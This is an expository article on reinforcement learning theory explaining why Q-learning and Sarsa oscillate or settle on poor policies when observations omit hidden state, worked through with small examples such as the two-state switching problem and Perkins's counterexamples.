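# Why value-based learners oscillate when their observations omit state that matters

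## What the learner sees, estimates and chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many of the best-known methods are value-based, meaning the learner estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Some of these methods provably find the best possible behaviour when the learner can observe everything about its situation that affects the outcome. When its observations omit something relevant, the proofs no longer apply. The learner may switch back and forth forever between two ways of behaving, or settle on a bad one, and more experience doesn't help.

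The oscillation comes from a loop in which the learner's estimates depend on how it has been behaving, and how it behaves next depends on those estimates.

### States, rewards and policies

At each time step, the learner takes an action in the world's current state, receives a reward, and the world moves to its next state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives the example of a learner that takes action 2 in state 65, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. Soon after, it takes action 2 in state 65 again, but receives 5 units and lands in state 44. This randomness causes no difficulty as long as the odds depend only on the current state and action. A world with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The property is roughly what "state" means in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*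 (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which defines it as all the information needed to predict the future from the present, so that the past adds nothing.

An observation is what the learner receives about the state. It can include the whole state, but often it doesn't. For example, a camera can show that a door is closed but not whether it is locked. Hidden state is the part of the state that affects outcomes but is missing from the observation, and an MDP with hidden state is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Hidden state looks like chance to the learner, because the same action at the same observation can yield a reward of 7 one time and 5 the next. But the odds of each outcome change with facts the learner can't observe, including facts that its own earlier actions brought about.

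The learner's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. Changing γ can change which route is best. In one of their examples, three routes have returns of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 at γ = 0.9, so the second is best, but at γ = 0.2 the first is best.

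A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same circumstances and stochastic if it sometimes picks different ones. It is memoryless if it uses only the current observation. In an MDP whose state is fully observed, at least one deterministic memoryless policy is optimal in every state, so the learner can consider only policies of that kind. The existence of such a policy is not guaranteed when part of the state is hidden.

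The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. The values under an optimal policy are $q_*(s,a)$, and a learner that had them would have nothing left to work out: it would pick the action with the largest value in each state. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q_*(s',a'),$$

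where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

The learner knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities in that equation. It has only experience, one step at a time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates *Q* and corrects one entry after each step:

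$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The learner's target is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action with the highest estimate. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards the target. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains an estimate.

Sarsa makes one change. It uses the next action $a'$ that the learner really takes, whether or not that action looks best:

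$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. In the next state, the best action has an estimate of 5, but the learner explores and takes an action with an estimate of 3. Q-learning's target is 5.5, so the current estimate rises to 2.35. Sarsa's target is 3.7, so the estimate rises to 2.17.

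Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the values of optimal behaviour while the learner does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it estimates the values of the policy the learner follows, exploration included. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses a three-state world to show that this difference can change which action has the higher value. From one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If the learner acts at random half the time, right is worth 58.6 and left 58.8, because exploration sometimes triggers a penalised action later on the right-hand route. For a learner that never explores, the two update rules are identical.

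Some exploration is necessary, since the learner only updates the actions it tries. Under ε-greedy choice it takes the highest-valued action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks uniformly at random. With *m* actions the favourite therefore has probability $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/m$ and every other action has $\varepsilon/m$. Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, uses

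$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}},$$

where a small β gives nearly random choice and a large β nearly greedy choice.

The difference between these two rules matters a lot for oscillation. ε-greedy choice depends only on the ranking of the estimates. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner chooses the higher-ranked action 95% of the time, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch that 95% to the other action. Softmax choice depends on the size of the gap between the estimates. At β = 1, an action whose estimate is 0.1 higher gets about 52.5% of the choices, and the other gets 47.5%.

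### Why the table converges when the state is in view

If two tables of estimates differ by at most *D* in any entry, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to both gives tables that differ by at most γ*D*. The immediate rewards are the same and cancel, the two maxima differ by at most *D*, averaging over next states can't widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. An operation that brings any two tables closer together like this is a contraction, and it leaves exactly one table unchanged, which here is $q_*$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Q-learning as a Monte Carlo approximation of this contraction, in which each update is a noisy sample of it for a single entry and the noise averages out.

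Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to $q_*$ with probability 1 under four conditions. Rewards are bounded. The estimates are stored in a look-up table with a separate entry for every state and action; Watkins and Dayan warn that other representations may not converge correctly. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/*n* on the *n*th visit. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gave the first machine-checked proof of convergence for learning from one continuous stream of experience, with actions drawn from a fixed policy.

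The theorem is useful because the learner's estimates converge to $q_*$, which depends only on the rewards, the transition probabilities and γ. The behaviour policy affects how often each entry is updated, but not the value it converges to. Sarsa lacks this independence even in an MDP. Singh and colleagues proved that it too reaches $q_*$, but only with an extra condition. Exploration must fade so that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, yet slowly enough that it still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Setting ε to *c*/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, with *c* between 0 and 1, is enough.

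The last condition, that the learner registers the state, is easy to miss because Watkins and Dayan build it into their description of the problem. Their proof depends on it. They imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. To simulate an action in a state, one deals down from the top until a card with that state and action turns up, tosses a biased coin to decide whether to use it, and if so replays what happened. As the deck grows, the replayed world comes to match the real one, because the outcomes on all the cards for a given state and action were drawn with the same probabilities. If the cards are labelled with observations instead of states, cards from quite different situations get the same label.

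### Perceptual aliasing

The usual name for this confusion, perceptual aliasing, comes from Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), though they first used the phrase a year earlier in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. In their block-moving task, a simulated robot earns a reward for picking up the green block in a pile, but it registers details of only the two blocks its markers point to. When its attention marker is on a blue block, piles with different numbers of blocks on top of the green one can look identical.

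Their definition also covered the reverse case, in which one state of the world produces different inputs depending on where the robot looks. Later authors, such as Demir (2021) in *Learning What to Memorize*, use the term only for two or more states that produce the same observation, which is the sense that matters here.

Aliasing can be harmless. A learner that ignores the colour of the table merges many states and loses nothing, and most problems would be too large to solve without some merging of this kind. Whitehead and Ballard worked out the conditions for harmless aliasing. One action must be best in all the merged states, and it must have the same optimal value in each. A shared best action is not enough on its own. In a corridor where the learner should always move right, they merged a position five steps from the goal with one two steps away. Moving right is correct in both, but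 it is worth 2,048 from five steps away and 4,000 from two, and a single entry in the value table cannot hold both numbers.

### The two-state switching problem

The smallest example of harmful aliasing comes from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan. It has two hidden states, *a* and *b*, and two actions, A and B. Taking A in state *a* or B in state *b* gives a reward of +1 and switches the state. Any other choice gives −1 and leaves the state unchanged.

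| Hidden state | Action | Reward | Next hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | A | +1 | *b* |
| *a* | B | −1 | *a* |
| *b* | B | +1 | *a* |
| *b* | A | −1 | *b* |

The observation is the same in both states, so it carries no information at all. A learner that could see the state would find the problem trivial: take the action that fits, every time, and collect +1 at every step. A learner with memory could manage nearly as well, since its last action and reward give the state away and its belief state (the probability of each hidden state given the history) becomes certain after one step. The memoryless learner has only two numbers to work with, *Q*(A) and *Q*(B). Its Q-learning update after taking A is

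$$Q(A) \leftarrow Q(A) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max\{Q(A), Q(B)\} - Q(A)\,\big],$$

and likewise for B.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan wrote the payoffs as *R* and −*R* and left *R* free to show that merging just two states reduces reward by an amount that grows with *R*, without limit. This refutes the common hope that the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning would decline only gradually as more of the state went missing.

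The convergence theorems require every hidden state to stay reachable under every policy. That condition fails here, because a learner that repeats one action forever can keep the world in the state where that action is wrong. The paper restores the condition by adding a tiny probability that the world moves on even after a wrong action, small enough to leave the returns almost unchanged.

### Divergence, oscillation and poor policies

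People often say that a learner in this position "fails to converge" or "is unstable", which runs together several different things.

In the switching problem, the value estimates cannot diverge, that is, grow without bound. No reward exceeds 1 in size, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ) in size, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Each update moves an estimate part of the way towards a target in the same range, so estimates that start between −10 and 10 stay there. The same argument applies to any table with bounded rewards, γ below 1 and step sizes no greater than 1, whatever the observations leave out. Divergence therefore points to a further cause, such as function approximation, where a formula or neural network with shared parameters replaces the table.

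Policy oscillation, by contrast, can occur while the value estimates stay bounded. Under ε-greedy choice, the policy changes whenever *Q*(A) and *Q*(B) swap order, and a very small change in either estimate can be enough to swap them. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, cite Geoffrey Gordon's result that one-step Sarsa with function approximation can oscillate between policies while its parameters remain in a bounded region, which Gordon called chattering. They add that this result gives little insight into how good the policies in that region are. An oscillating learner may well receive more reward than one that has settled on a single policy.

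That leaves convergence to a poor policy, where the estimates and the policy both stop changing but the reward is low. This counts as a failure of the algorithm only if a better policy was available using the same observations, because with hidden state even the best memoryless policy may earn far less than a learner that sees everything.

Young and Sutton show that the order of rewards alone can determine whether a learner oscillates. They built three small worlds in which the learner chooses once between a left path, worth 0 in total, and a right path, worth 2. The worlds differ only in the order of the rewards along each path. The learner can tell the states apart, but its value function groups some of them together, so the aliasing is in its estimates rather than its observations. It alternates between fully evaluating its current policy and switching greedily to whichever path looks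 better. In one world, it switches between left and right forever. In another, it stays with whichever path it picks first. In the third, it ends up on the left path from every starting point, and its estimates for the states it visits there are exactly right.

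## Why estimated values depend on the policy being followed

In the two-state switching problem, the learner keeps a single estimate for action A, even though A yields a reward of +1 in one hidden state and −1 in the other. Each update moves the estimate towards the latest outcome, so over many updates it approaches an average. Each hidden state's weight in that average depends on how often the world is in that state when the learner takes A, which depends on the learner's policy.

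In this problem, taking A always leaves the world in state *b*, and taking B always leaves it in state *a*, whichever state it was in before. So a learner that picks A at random 90% of the time spends 90% of its time in *b*, where A is the wrong action, while one that picks B 90% of the time spends 90% of its time in *a*, where B is wrong.

### The occupancy distribution

Singh and colleagues put this weighting into exact form. Suppose the learner follows a fixed policy π for so long that the fraction of time the world spends in each hidden state *s* settles down to $P^\pi(s)$. The occupancy distribution for an observation *X* is then

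$$P^\pi(s \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid s)\,P^\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(X \mid s')\,P^\pi(s')}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in state *s* given observation *X* is proportional to $P(X \mid s)\,P^\pi(s)$. The policy $\pi$ changes only the second factor, the probability of being in *s*, because the sensors determine how likely *s* is to produce *X*.

A hidden state has a true value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from that state under π, whether or not the learner can see the state. Singh and colleagues therefore define the true value of an observation as the average of the true values behind it:

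$$V^\pi(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X)\, V^\pi(s).$$

A change of policy now changes both the value of each hidden state, as it would in any MDP, and the weights. Because the weights change, a new policy can raise the value of one observation while lowering the value of another. Singh and colleagues give an example in which no policy maximises the value of every observation at once.

### What TD(0) converges to

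TD(0) is the simplest bootstrapping method for evaluating a fixed policy. It keeps one value for each observation and, after a step from *X* to $X'$ with reward *r*, moves $V(X)$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(X')$. Singh and colleagues proved that with hidden state it still converges with probability 1, to the solution of

$$V(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X)\Big[ R^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{X'} P^\pi(s, X')\, V(X') \Big].$$

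Here $R^\pi(s)$ is the expected immediate reward in hidden state *s* under π, and $P^\pi(s,X')$ is the probability that the next observation is $X'$. The proof requires step sizes that meet the usual conditions and never increase, and a hidden world that settles into one long-run distribution under every stationary policy (one that doesn't change over time).

This solution generally differs from the true value of the observation because the true value accounts for what follows from each particular next state. TD(0) uses only $V(X')$, which is an average over all the states that produce the observation $X'$.

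Singh and colleagues give a small example in which hidden state makes TD(0) learn the wrong values. Two equally common observations both lead, without reward, to the same third observation. That third observation can come from either of two hidden states, one that gives a reward of 2 on the next step and one that gives none. The first observation always leads to the rewarding state, and the second always leads to the other. With γ = 0.9 and ignoring later rewards, the first observation is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 0. TD(0) assigns 0.9 to both because it estimates their values from the value of the third observation, which is an average over the two hidden states.

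### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning is harder to analyse because the policy normally changes as the estimates do. Singh and colleagues removed that complication by fixing the behaviour policy π in advance, with a non-zero probability for every action. Under the same conditions on the step sizes, Q-learning then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

$$Q(X,a) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X, a)\Big[ R^a(s) + \gamma \sum_{X'} P^a(s, X')\, \max_{a'} Q(X',a') \Big].$$

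$R^a(s)$ is the expected reward for action *a* in hidden state *s*, and $P^a(s,X')$ is the probability that *a* taken in *s* leads to observation $X'$. The weight $P^\pi(s \mid X,a)$ is the long-run probability that the world is in *s* when the learner sees *X* and takes *a*. If the behaviour policy is memoryless, the weights are the same for every action, because the choice of action gives no further information about the hidden state.

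The proof uses a version of Q-learning that accumulates its changes for *M* steps and then applies them together. If *M* is large enough, the hidden states occur in each batch at very nearly their long-run frequencies. Each batch update is then close to one application of the right-hand side above, which is a contraction for the same reason as in the ordinary Bellman equation. Singh and colleagues then show that the difference between batch and step-by-step updating vanishes in the limit.

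Aliasing alone, then, doesn't make Q-learning oscillate. As long as the behaviour policy stays fixed, the weights stay fixed, and the table converges as it would in an MDP. The equation is the Bellman optimality equation of an invented MDP whose states are the observations and whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over hidden states.

Each behaviour policy produces a different invented MDP. When the learner observes the state, the values Q-learning converges to don't depend on the behaviour policy, but Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage. In Watkins and Dayan's deck of cards, the behaviour policy determines the mix of hidden states behind each label.

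### The switching problem with fixed behaviour

Let the learner choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, whatever its estimates. The occupancy distribution is 10% for state *a* and 90% for state *b*. The average immediate reward for A is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and for B it is +0.8. With only one observation, the limit equation shrinks to two lines:

$$Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9\,\max\{Q(A),Q(B)\}, \qquad Q(A) = -0.8 + 0.9\,\max\{Q(A),Q(B)\}.$$

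B has the larger value, so $Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9\,Q(B)$, which gives $Q(B) = 8$. Then $Q(A) = -0.8 + 7.2 = 6.4$.

A learner that acts on these estimates will always play B, with a predicted return of 8. In the best case, the world starts in *b*. The first B then earns +1 and moves the world to *a*, and every later B earns −1 and leaves it there, so the return is 1 − 9 = −8. If the world starts in *a*, the return is −10.

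The estimate of 8 would be right in the invented MDP, where B gives an average reward of 0.8 no matter how many times the learner has just used it. In the real problem, B's average reward is high only because the learner rarely uses it. The 90% occupancy of *b* comes from playing A, and it disappears when the learner stops playing A.

The ranking of the two actions is correct, though, as long as the policy stays the same. Under the 90/10 policy, the true values of the hidden states are −4.96 for *a* and −6.56 for *b*. Taking B once and then returning to that policy has an expected return of about −3.66, against −6.70 for taking A once. The learner goes wrong when it changes its policy to favour B because of this one-step advantage.

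TD(0) again evaluates the policy correctly. The 90/10 learner loses 0.64 per step on average, and TD(0) converges to −0.64/(1 − 0.9) = −6.4, which is the true value of the observation. Sarsa with this fixed behaviour is equivalent to TD(0) on observation-action pairs, and it would settle on −4.96 for B and −6.56 for A. Unlike Q-learning's estimates, these are realistic for a learner that is losing money, but they favour B by the same 1.6.

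Repeating the Q-learning calculation for other fixed policies gives the following limits.

| Share of A in behaviour | Time in state *b* | Limit of *Q*(A) | Limit of *Q*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6.4 | 8 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 8 | 6.4 |

The higher estimate always goes to the action that the learner takes less often. Only an even split makes the two equal.

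### Agent states and function approximation

A learner with some memory can use an agent state that holds more than its current observation, such as a window of recent observations and actions or the memory of a recurrent network. Several recent theorems extend the Q-learning result to such learners, and in all of them the estimated values still depend on the policy being followed.

Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, study a window of fixed length and treat the result of Singh and colleagues as the special case with no memory. They allow the hidden state to be continuous. They show that Q-learning converges if the hidden state has a unique long-run distribution under the exploration policy, the learner tries every action with every window infinitely often, and the step size is one divided by the number of visits so far. The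 weights in the limit are that long-run distribution updated by Bayes' rule on the contents of the window, so the exploration policy affects them through the prior. In the switching problem, a window that includes the last action identifies the hidden state, so the prior has no influence and the learner finds the optimal policy. When the window leaves some doubt, the prior still affects the weights, and Kara and Yüksel bound the resulting loss.

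Their condition on step sizes is stricter than the one for MDPs, and they explain why with a world that alternates between two states. If the step size is zero on every even step, the learner learns from only one of the two states, even though the step sizes can satisfy the usual conditions on their sums. Similarly, in the switching problem, a learner with the 90/10 behaviour that updated its estimates only on steps following an A would learn only about state *b*, and its estimates would converge to 10 for B and 8 for A.

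Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, cover any agent state that the learner updates step by step from its last agent state, its last action and the new observation. Writing μ for the behaviour policy and *z* for the agent state, their limit for an unchanging policy is

$$Q_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P_\mu(z' \mid z,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_\mu(z',a'),$$

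where $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is the occupancy distribution for agent state *z* and $P_\mu$ averages the transitions in the same way. (The full theorem also covers behaviour that repeats in a fixed cycle.) They assume finite sets of states, actions and observations. The hidden state, observation, agent state and action must together settle into a limiting distribution in which every pair of agent state and action has positive probability. For the step sizes they ask only for the usual conditions on the sums, which one has to read as excluding schedules that favour one hidden state over another, like the one that skips every step after a B.

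Sinha and colleagues explain that the subscript μ appears because an agent state is usually not an information state. An information state is a summary of history that predicts the next reward and the next summary as well as the full history would. The belief state is one example. It weights each hidden state by its probability given the history of observations and actions, and that probability does not depend on the policy that produced the history.

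Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* that recurrent Q-learning converges under a fixed exploration policy when the network's memory can take only finitely many values and each value has its own table entries. They too found that the quality of the limit depends on the exploration policy as well as on what the memory represents.

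These results all concern tables. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) replaces the table with a weighted sum of fixed features, for processes in which the present observation may not be enough to predict the future. For evaluating a fixed policy with TD(0), Kara assumes that long-run averages converge, that the influence of the past fades fast enough, and that the features are bounded and none is redundant. The estimates then converge to the same limit as if the data had come from an ordinary MDP, which Kara calls the stationary regime MDP. Its rewards and transitions are long-run averages under the policy, so a different policy gives a different MDP. Kara bounds the error of the estimates, relative to the true values in this MDP, by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of the best fit that the features allow. The bound does not cover the difference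 between this MDP and the real problem.

Q-learning with features may not converge even when behaviour is fixed. Kara lists three special cases in which it does: the features represent the rewards and transitions of the stationary regime MDP exactly, the exploration policy covers the features well enough compared with the greedy policy, or the features divide the space into cells, which reduces the method to tabular Q-learning. Because convergence can also fail when the learner observes the whole state, a network that fails to converge under fixed behaviour isn't evidence of hidden state.

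### Local and global impairment

Aliasing harms a policy in two ways, which Steven Whitehead called local and global impairment in his 1992 doctoral thesis. *Learning in a State of Confusion* (Crook and Hayes, 2003) illustrates both with navigation problems.

Local impairment is a wrong choice at the aliased observation itself. Crook and Hayes describe a simulated robot on a 9-by-6 grid with obstacles. The robot senses only the eight squares around it, so three places look identical. In one the robot should go north, in another south, and in the third it makes no difference. A memoryless robot that always goes north is right in two of the three. The loss in this grid is small. Summed over every starting square, a robot that knows its position takes 404 steps to reach the goal, and one following the best memoryless policy takes 416. In the switching problem, by contrast, the loss is severe,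 and all of it is local impairment.

Global impairment is a wrong choice in a state the learner can identify perfectly well. The standard example is Whitehead and Ballard's corridor, where the learner should always move right. The positions run from 0 on the left to 6 on the right, with the goal after position 6. The reward at the goal is 5,000 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, so position 2 is worth 2,048 and position 5 is worth 4,000, but these two positions look the same to the learner.

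Suppose the learner's behaviour takes it through positions 2 and 5 equally often. The Q-learning limit equation then gives about 2,941 for the entry they share. Position 4 leads to position 5, so its estimated value is 0.8 times the shared entry, or about 2,353, although its true value is 3,200. From position 3, which the learner never confuses with another position, moving left leads to position 2, valued at 2,941, and moving right leads to position 4, valued at 2,353. The learner therefore prefers to move left, away from the goal. Whitehead and Ballard call the peak at position 2 an aberrational maximum, because it makes a position far from the goal look better than closer ones.

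Bootstrapping carries the error to position 3. If the learner always moved right and averaged full returns, the shared entry would be 3,024, halfway between 2,048 and 4,000. Position 4 would have its correct value of 3,200, and moving right from position 3 would still look better. With one-step bootstrapping, position 4's value is the shared entry discounted by one step, so position 4 can never look as good as position 2.

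When Whitehead and Ballard let the policy adapt, it moved away from the optimal policy and then oscillated. As the learner turns back more often at position 3, it reaches position 5 less often, so the shared entry falls and moving right looks better again. The learner then reaches position 5 more often, and the entry recovers. This cycle happens only if some estimates lag behind others. In the limit equation, position 4 is worth 0.8 times the shared entry whatever the weights, so if behaviour were fixed, the preference for turning back would be permanent. But while the policy is changing, the estimate for position 4 can be out of date, because the learner seldom goes there once it starts turning back.

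## Small problems in which Q-learning and Sarsa cannot settle

The limits for fixed behaviour apply to a learner that chooses actions without using its own value estimates. An ordinary Q-learning or Sarsa learner uses its estimates to choose actions, so its behaviour changes whenever their ranking changes.

The same limits can still show that such a learner never settles. Suppose an ε-greedy learner settles, meaning that its greedy policy eventually stops changing. Its behaviour is then fixed, so its estimates converge to the limits for that behaviour. If a different action has the highest limit, the estimates must eventually change order and the greedy policy must change with them, which contradicts the supposition. A small problem has only a few deterministic policies, so one can test each in turn, and if they all fail, the learner keeps switching forever.

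In the two-state switching problem, both policies fail, because the higher estimate always goes to the action the learner takes less often. Switching does little harm there, because the two policies are equally bad. Perkins (2001) gave two problems, in the appendices of the technical report *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, in which one policy is clearly better than the other but the learner still can't stay with the better one.

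### A good route and a bad route

In the first problem, the learner chooses between actions once per episode, in state 0. Each later state has only one available action.

| State | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The good route leads to state 1, the bad route to state 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Moves on to state 2 | 0 |
| 2 | The episode ends | +1 |
| 3 | The episode ends | −1 |

States 2 and 3 produce the same observation, so they share one entry in the value table. The learner can tell states 0 and 1 apart from everything else.

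Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let ε be 0.1. Perkins defines ε as the total probability of taking the lower-rated action, so the learner takes its preferred route in 90% of episodes and the other route in 10%.

Suppose the learner has settled on the good route. When it reaches the shared observation, 90% of the time it is in state 2 and 10% of the time it is in state 3, so the shared entry converges to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. State 1 is one step earlier, so its entry converges to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The good route leads to state 1, so the estimate for that route is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. The bad route leads straight to the shared observation, so its estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The learner therefore switches to the bad route, which has the higher estimate.

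If the learner instead settles on the bad route, the proportions reverse, the shared entry converges to −0.8, and every other estimate also changes sign.

| | Estimate while mostly taking the good route | Estimate while mostly taking the bad route | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good route | 0.648 | −0.648 | 0.81 |
| Bad route | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.9 |

The good route now looks better, so the learner switches back. Each policy produces estimates that favour the other, although the routes differ in true value by 1.71.

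The bad route's estimate can be this wrong because the −1 never updates it directly. When the learner tries the bad route, it moves that route's entry towards 0.9 times the shared entry. It receives the −1 only on the next step, and this lowers the shared entry instead, where the −1 is averaged with the many rewards of +1 from the good route. The comparison in state 0 then depends only on how many steps each route takes to reach the shared observation. The shorter route looks better when the shared value is positive, because that value is discounted less, and the longer route looks better when it is negative, because discounting shrinks the loss. The same error made position 2 look better than position 4 in Whitehead and Ballard's corridor.

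The argument works for any discount factor below 1 and any ε between 0 and 0.5. Under the good policy the two estimates are $\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)$, and under the bad policy they are the negatives of these. Reducing exploration slowly brings Sarsa to the optimal policy when the learner observes the state, but it doesn't help here, because the gap in favour of the wrong route grows from 0.072 to 0.09 as ε shrinks towards 0.

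Q-learning and Sarsa make identical updates in this problem. They can differ only when the next state offers a choice of actions, and here no state after the first does.

### A problem that defeats every λ

Perkins points out that a learner using full returns would have no trouble with the first problem. The return is always 0.81 for the good route and −0.9 for the bad route, whatever the learner does in other episodes. Bootstrapping through the shared entry causes the whole error.

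Sarsa(λ) extends Sarsa to use longer returns. It keeps an eligibility trace, a record of the learner's recent actions, and applies each correction to those actions too, with a weight that is multiplied by λ for each step back. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Sarsa, and at λ = 1 it learns from full returns. In the first problem, any λ above about 0.04 makes the good route a stable choice at these settings. A natural guess, which Perkins attributes to Mark Pendrith among others, was that for every problem with hidden state, Sarsa(λ) converges whenever λ exceeds some threshold below 1.

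Perkins's second problem is a counterexample to this. An episode consists of two choices between action 0 and action 1. The observation is the same both times, so the learner can't tell which choice it is making or what it chose before. The reward comes at the end, is undiscounted, and depends on the pair of actions. Perkins left the rewards general, and the following values fit his conditions.

| Actions taken | Reward |
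|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

A memoryless learner has two deterministic policies here, always 0 and always 1, which earn 0 and 1. (A random policy can do better than both: taking action 0 a third of the time earns 4/3 on average.)

The oscillation is easiest to follow with full returns (λ = 1). Suppose the learner takes action 0 with probability 0.9. Out of 100 episodes, about 81 are 0, 0, about 18 are mixed and 1 is 1, 1. The estimate for each action converges to the average reward of the episodes that contain it. Action 1 appears in 19 episodes, 18 of which have a reward of 2, so its estimate is 37/19, or about 1.95. Action 0 appears in 99 episodes, 81 of which have no reward, so its estimate is about 0.36. The learner therefore switches to action 1. Now 81 episodes are 1, 1, with a reward of 1 each, and 18 of the 19 episodes containing action 0 are mixed.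 The estimates become about 1.18 for action 1 and 1.89 for action 0, so the learner switches back.

The rarely tried action always looks better because it is nearly always paired with the common one, and mixed pairs give the highest reward. Once the learner adopts the rare action as its usual choice, it mostly pairs that action with itself.

Bootstrapping changes the numbers but not the ranking. Let *p* be the probability of action 0, let *q* = 1 − *p*, and write $r_{01}$ for the reward after 0 and then 1, and so on. Perkins's limits are

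$$Q(0) = \frac{p\,r_{00} + q\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(1) + \lambda\, r_{01} + r_{10}\big]}{p + 2q},$$

$$Q(1) = \frac{q\,r_{11} + p\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(0) + \lambda\, r_{10} + r_{01}\big]}{q + 2p}.$$

Each action's estimate is a weighted average over the episodes that contain that action. If the action comes second, its target is the actual reward. If it comes first and the other action follows, its target is λ times the reward plus (1 − λ) times the other action's estimate.

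| Behaviour | λ | Estimate for action 0 | Estimate for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% action 0 | 0 | 0.285 | 1.135 |
| 90% action 0 | 1 | 0.364 | 1.947 |
| 90% action 1 | 0 | 1.485 | 1.135 |
| 90% action 1 | 1 | 1.895 | 1.182 |

As exploration shrinks towards zero, the estimates of a learner that favours action 0 approach 0 for action 0 and 1 + λ for action 1. For a learner that favours action 1, they approach 1 for action 1 and (3 + λ)/2 for action 0. In both cases, the less-used action has the higher estimate for every λ from 0 to 1.

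The proof needs both mixed pairs to pay more than either repeated pair. Under "always 0", the estimate for action 1 approaches

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r_{01} + (1-\lambda)\,r_{00} + \lambda\, r_{10}\big].$$

Since $r_{10}$ is greater than $r_{00}$, this is at least the average of $r_{01}$ and $r_{00}$. That average is greater than $r_{00}$, which is the limit for action 0. The argument against "always 1" is symmetric. Both inequalities are strict and the limits change smoothly with *p*, so the inequalities still hold when the learner explores a little.

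The limits above are for replacing traces, where repeating an action resets its weight in the trace to 1. Perkins also did the calculation for accumulating traces, where the weights of repeated actions add up, and found the same limits as exploration approaches zero.

Unlike the first problem, this one prevents the learner from settling only if exploration is fairly rare. With the rewards in the table, the contradiction holds for every λ if the learner takes the lower-rated action less than a third of the time. At 40%, Sarsa with λ = 0 could settle on a nearly random policy that favours action 1, with estimates of 1.36 for action 1 and 1.26 for action 0.

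Perkins writes that the "least flattering" description of his example is that Sarsa(λ) oscillates between the worst and best policies available. This is true if only the two deterministic policies are compared.

### Why full returns are not enough

In the first problem, the learner chooses a route once per episode, so trying a route once earns the same return as adopting it as a policy. In the second, the learner meets the same observation twice. Taking action 1 once and action 0 the other time earns 2, but adopting action 1 as a policy means taking it both times, which earns 1. The learner adopts action 1 because of an estimate that is accurate for taking it once but wrong for taking it both times.

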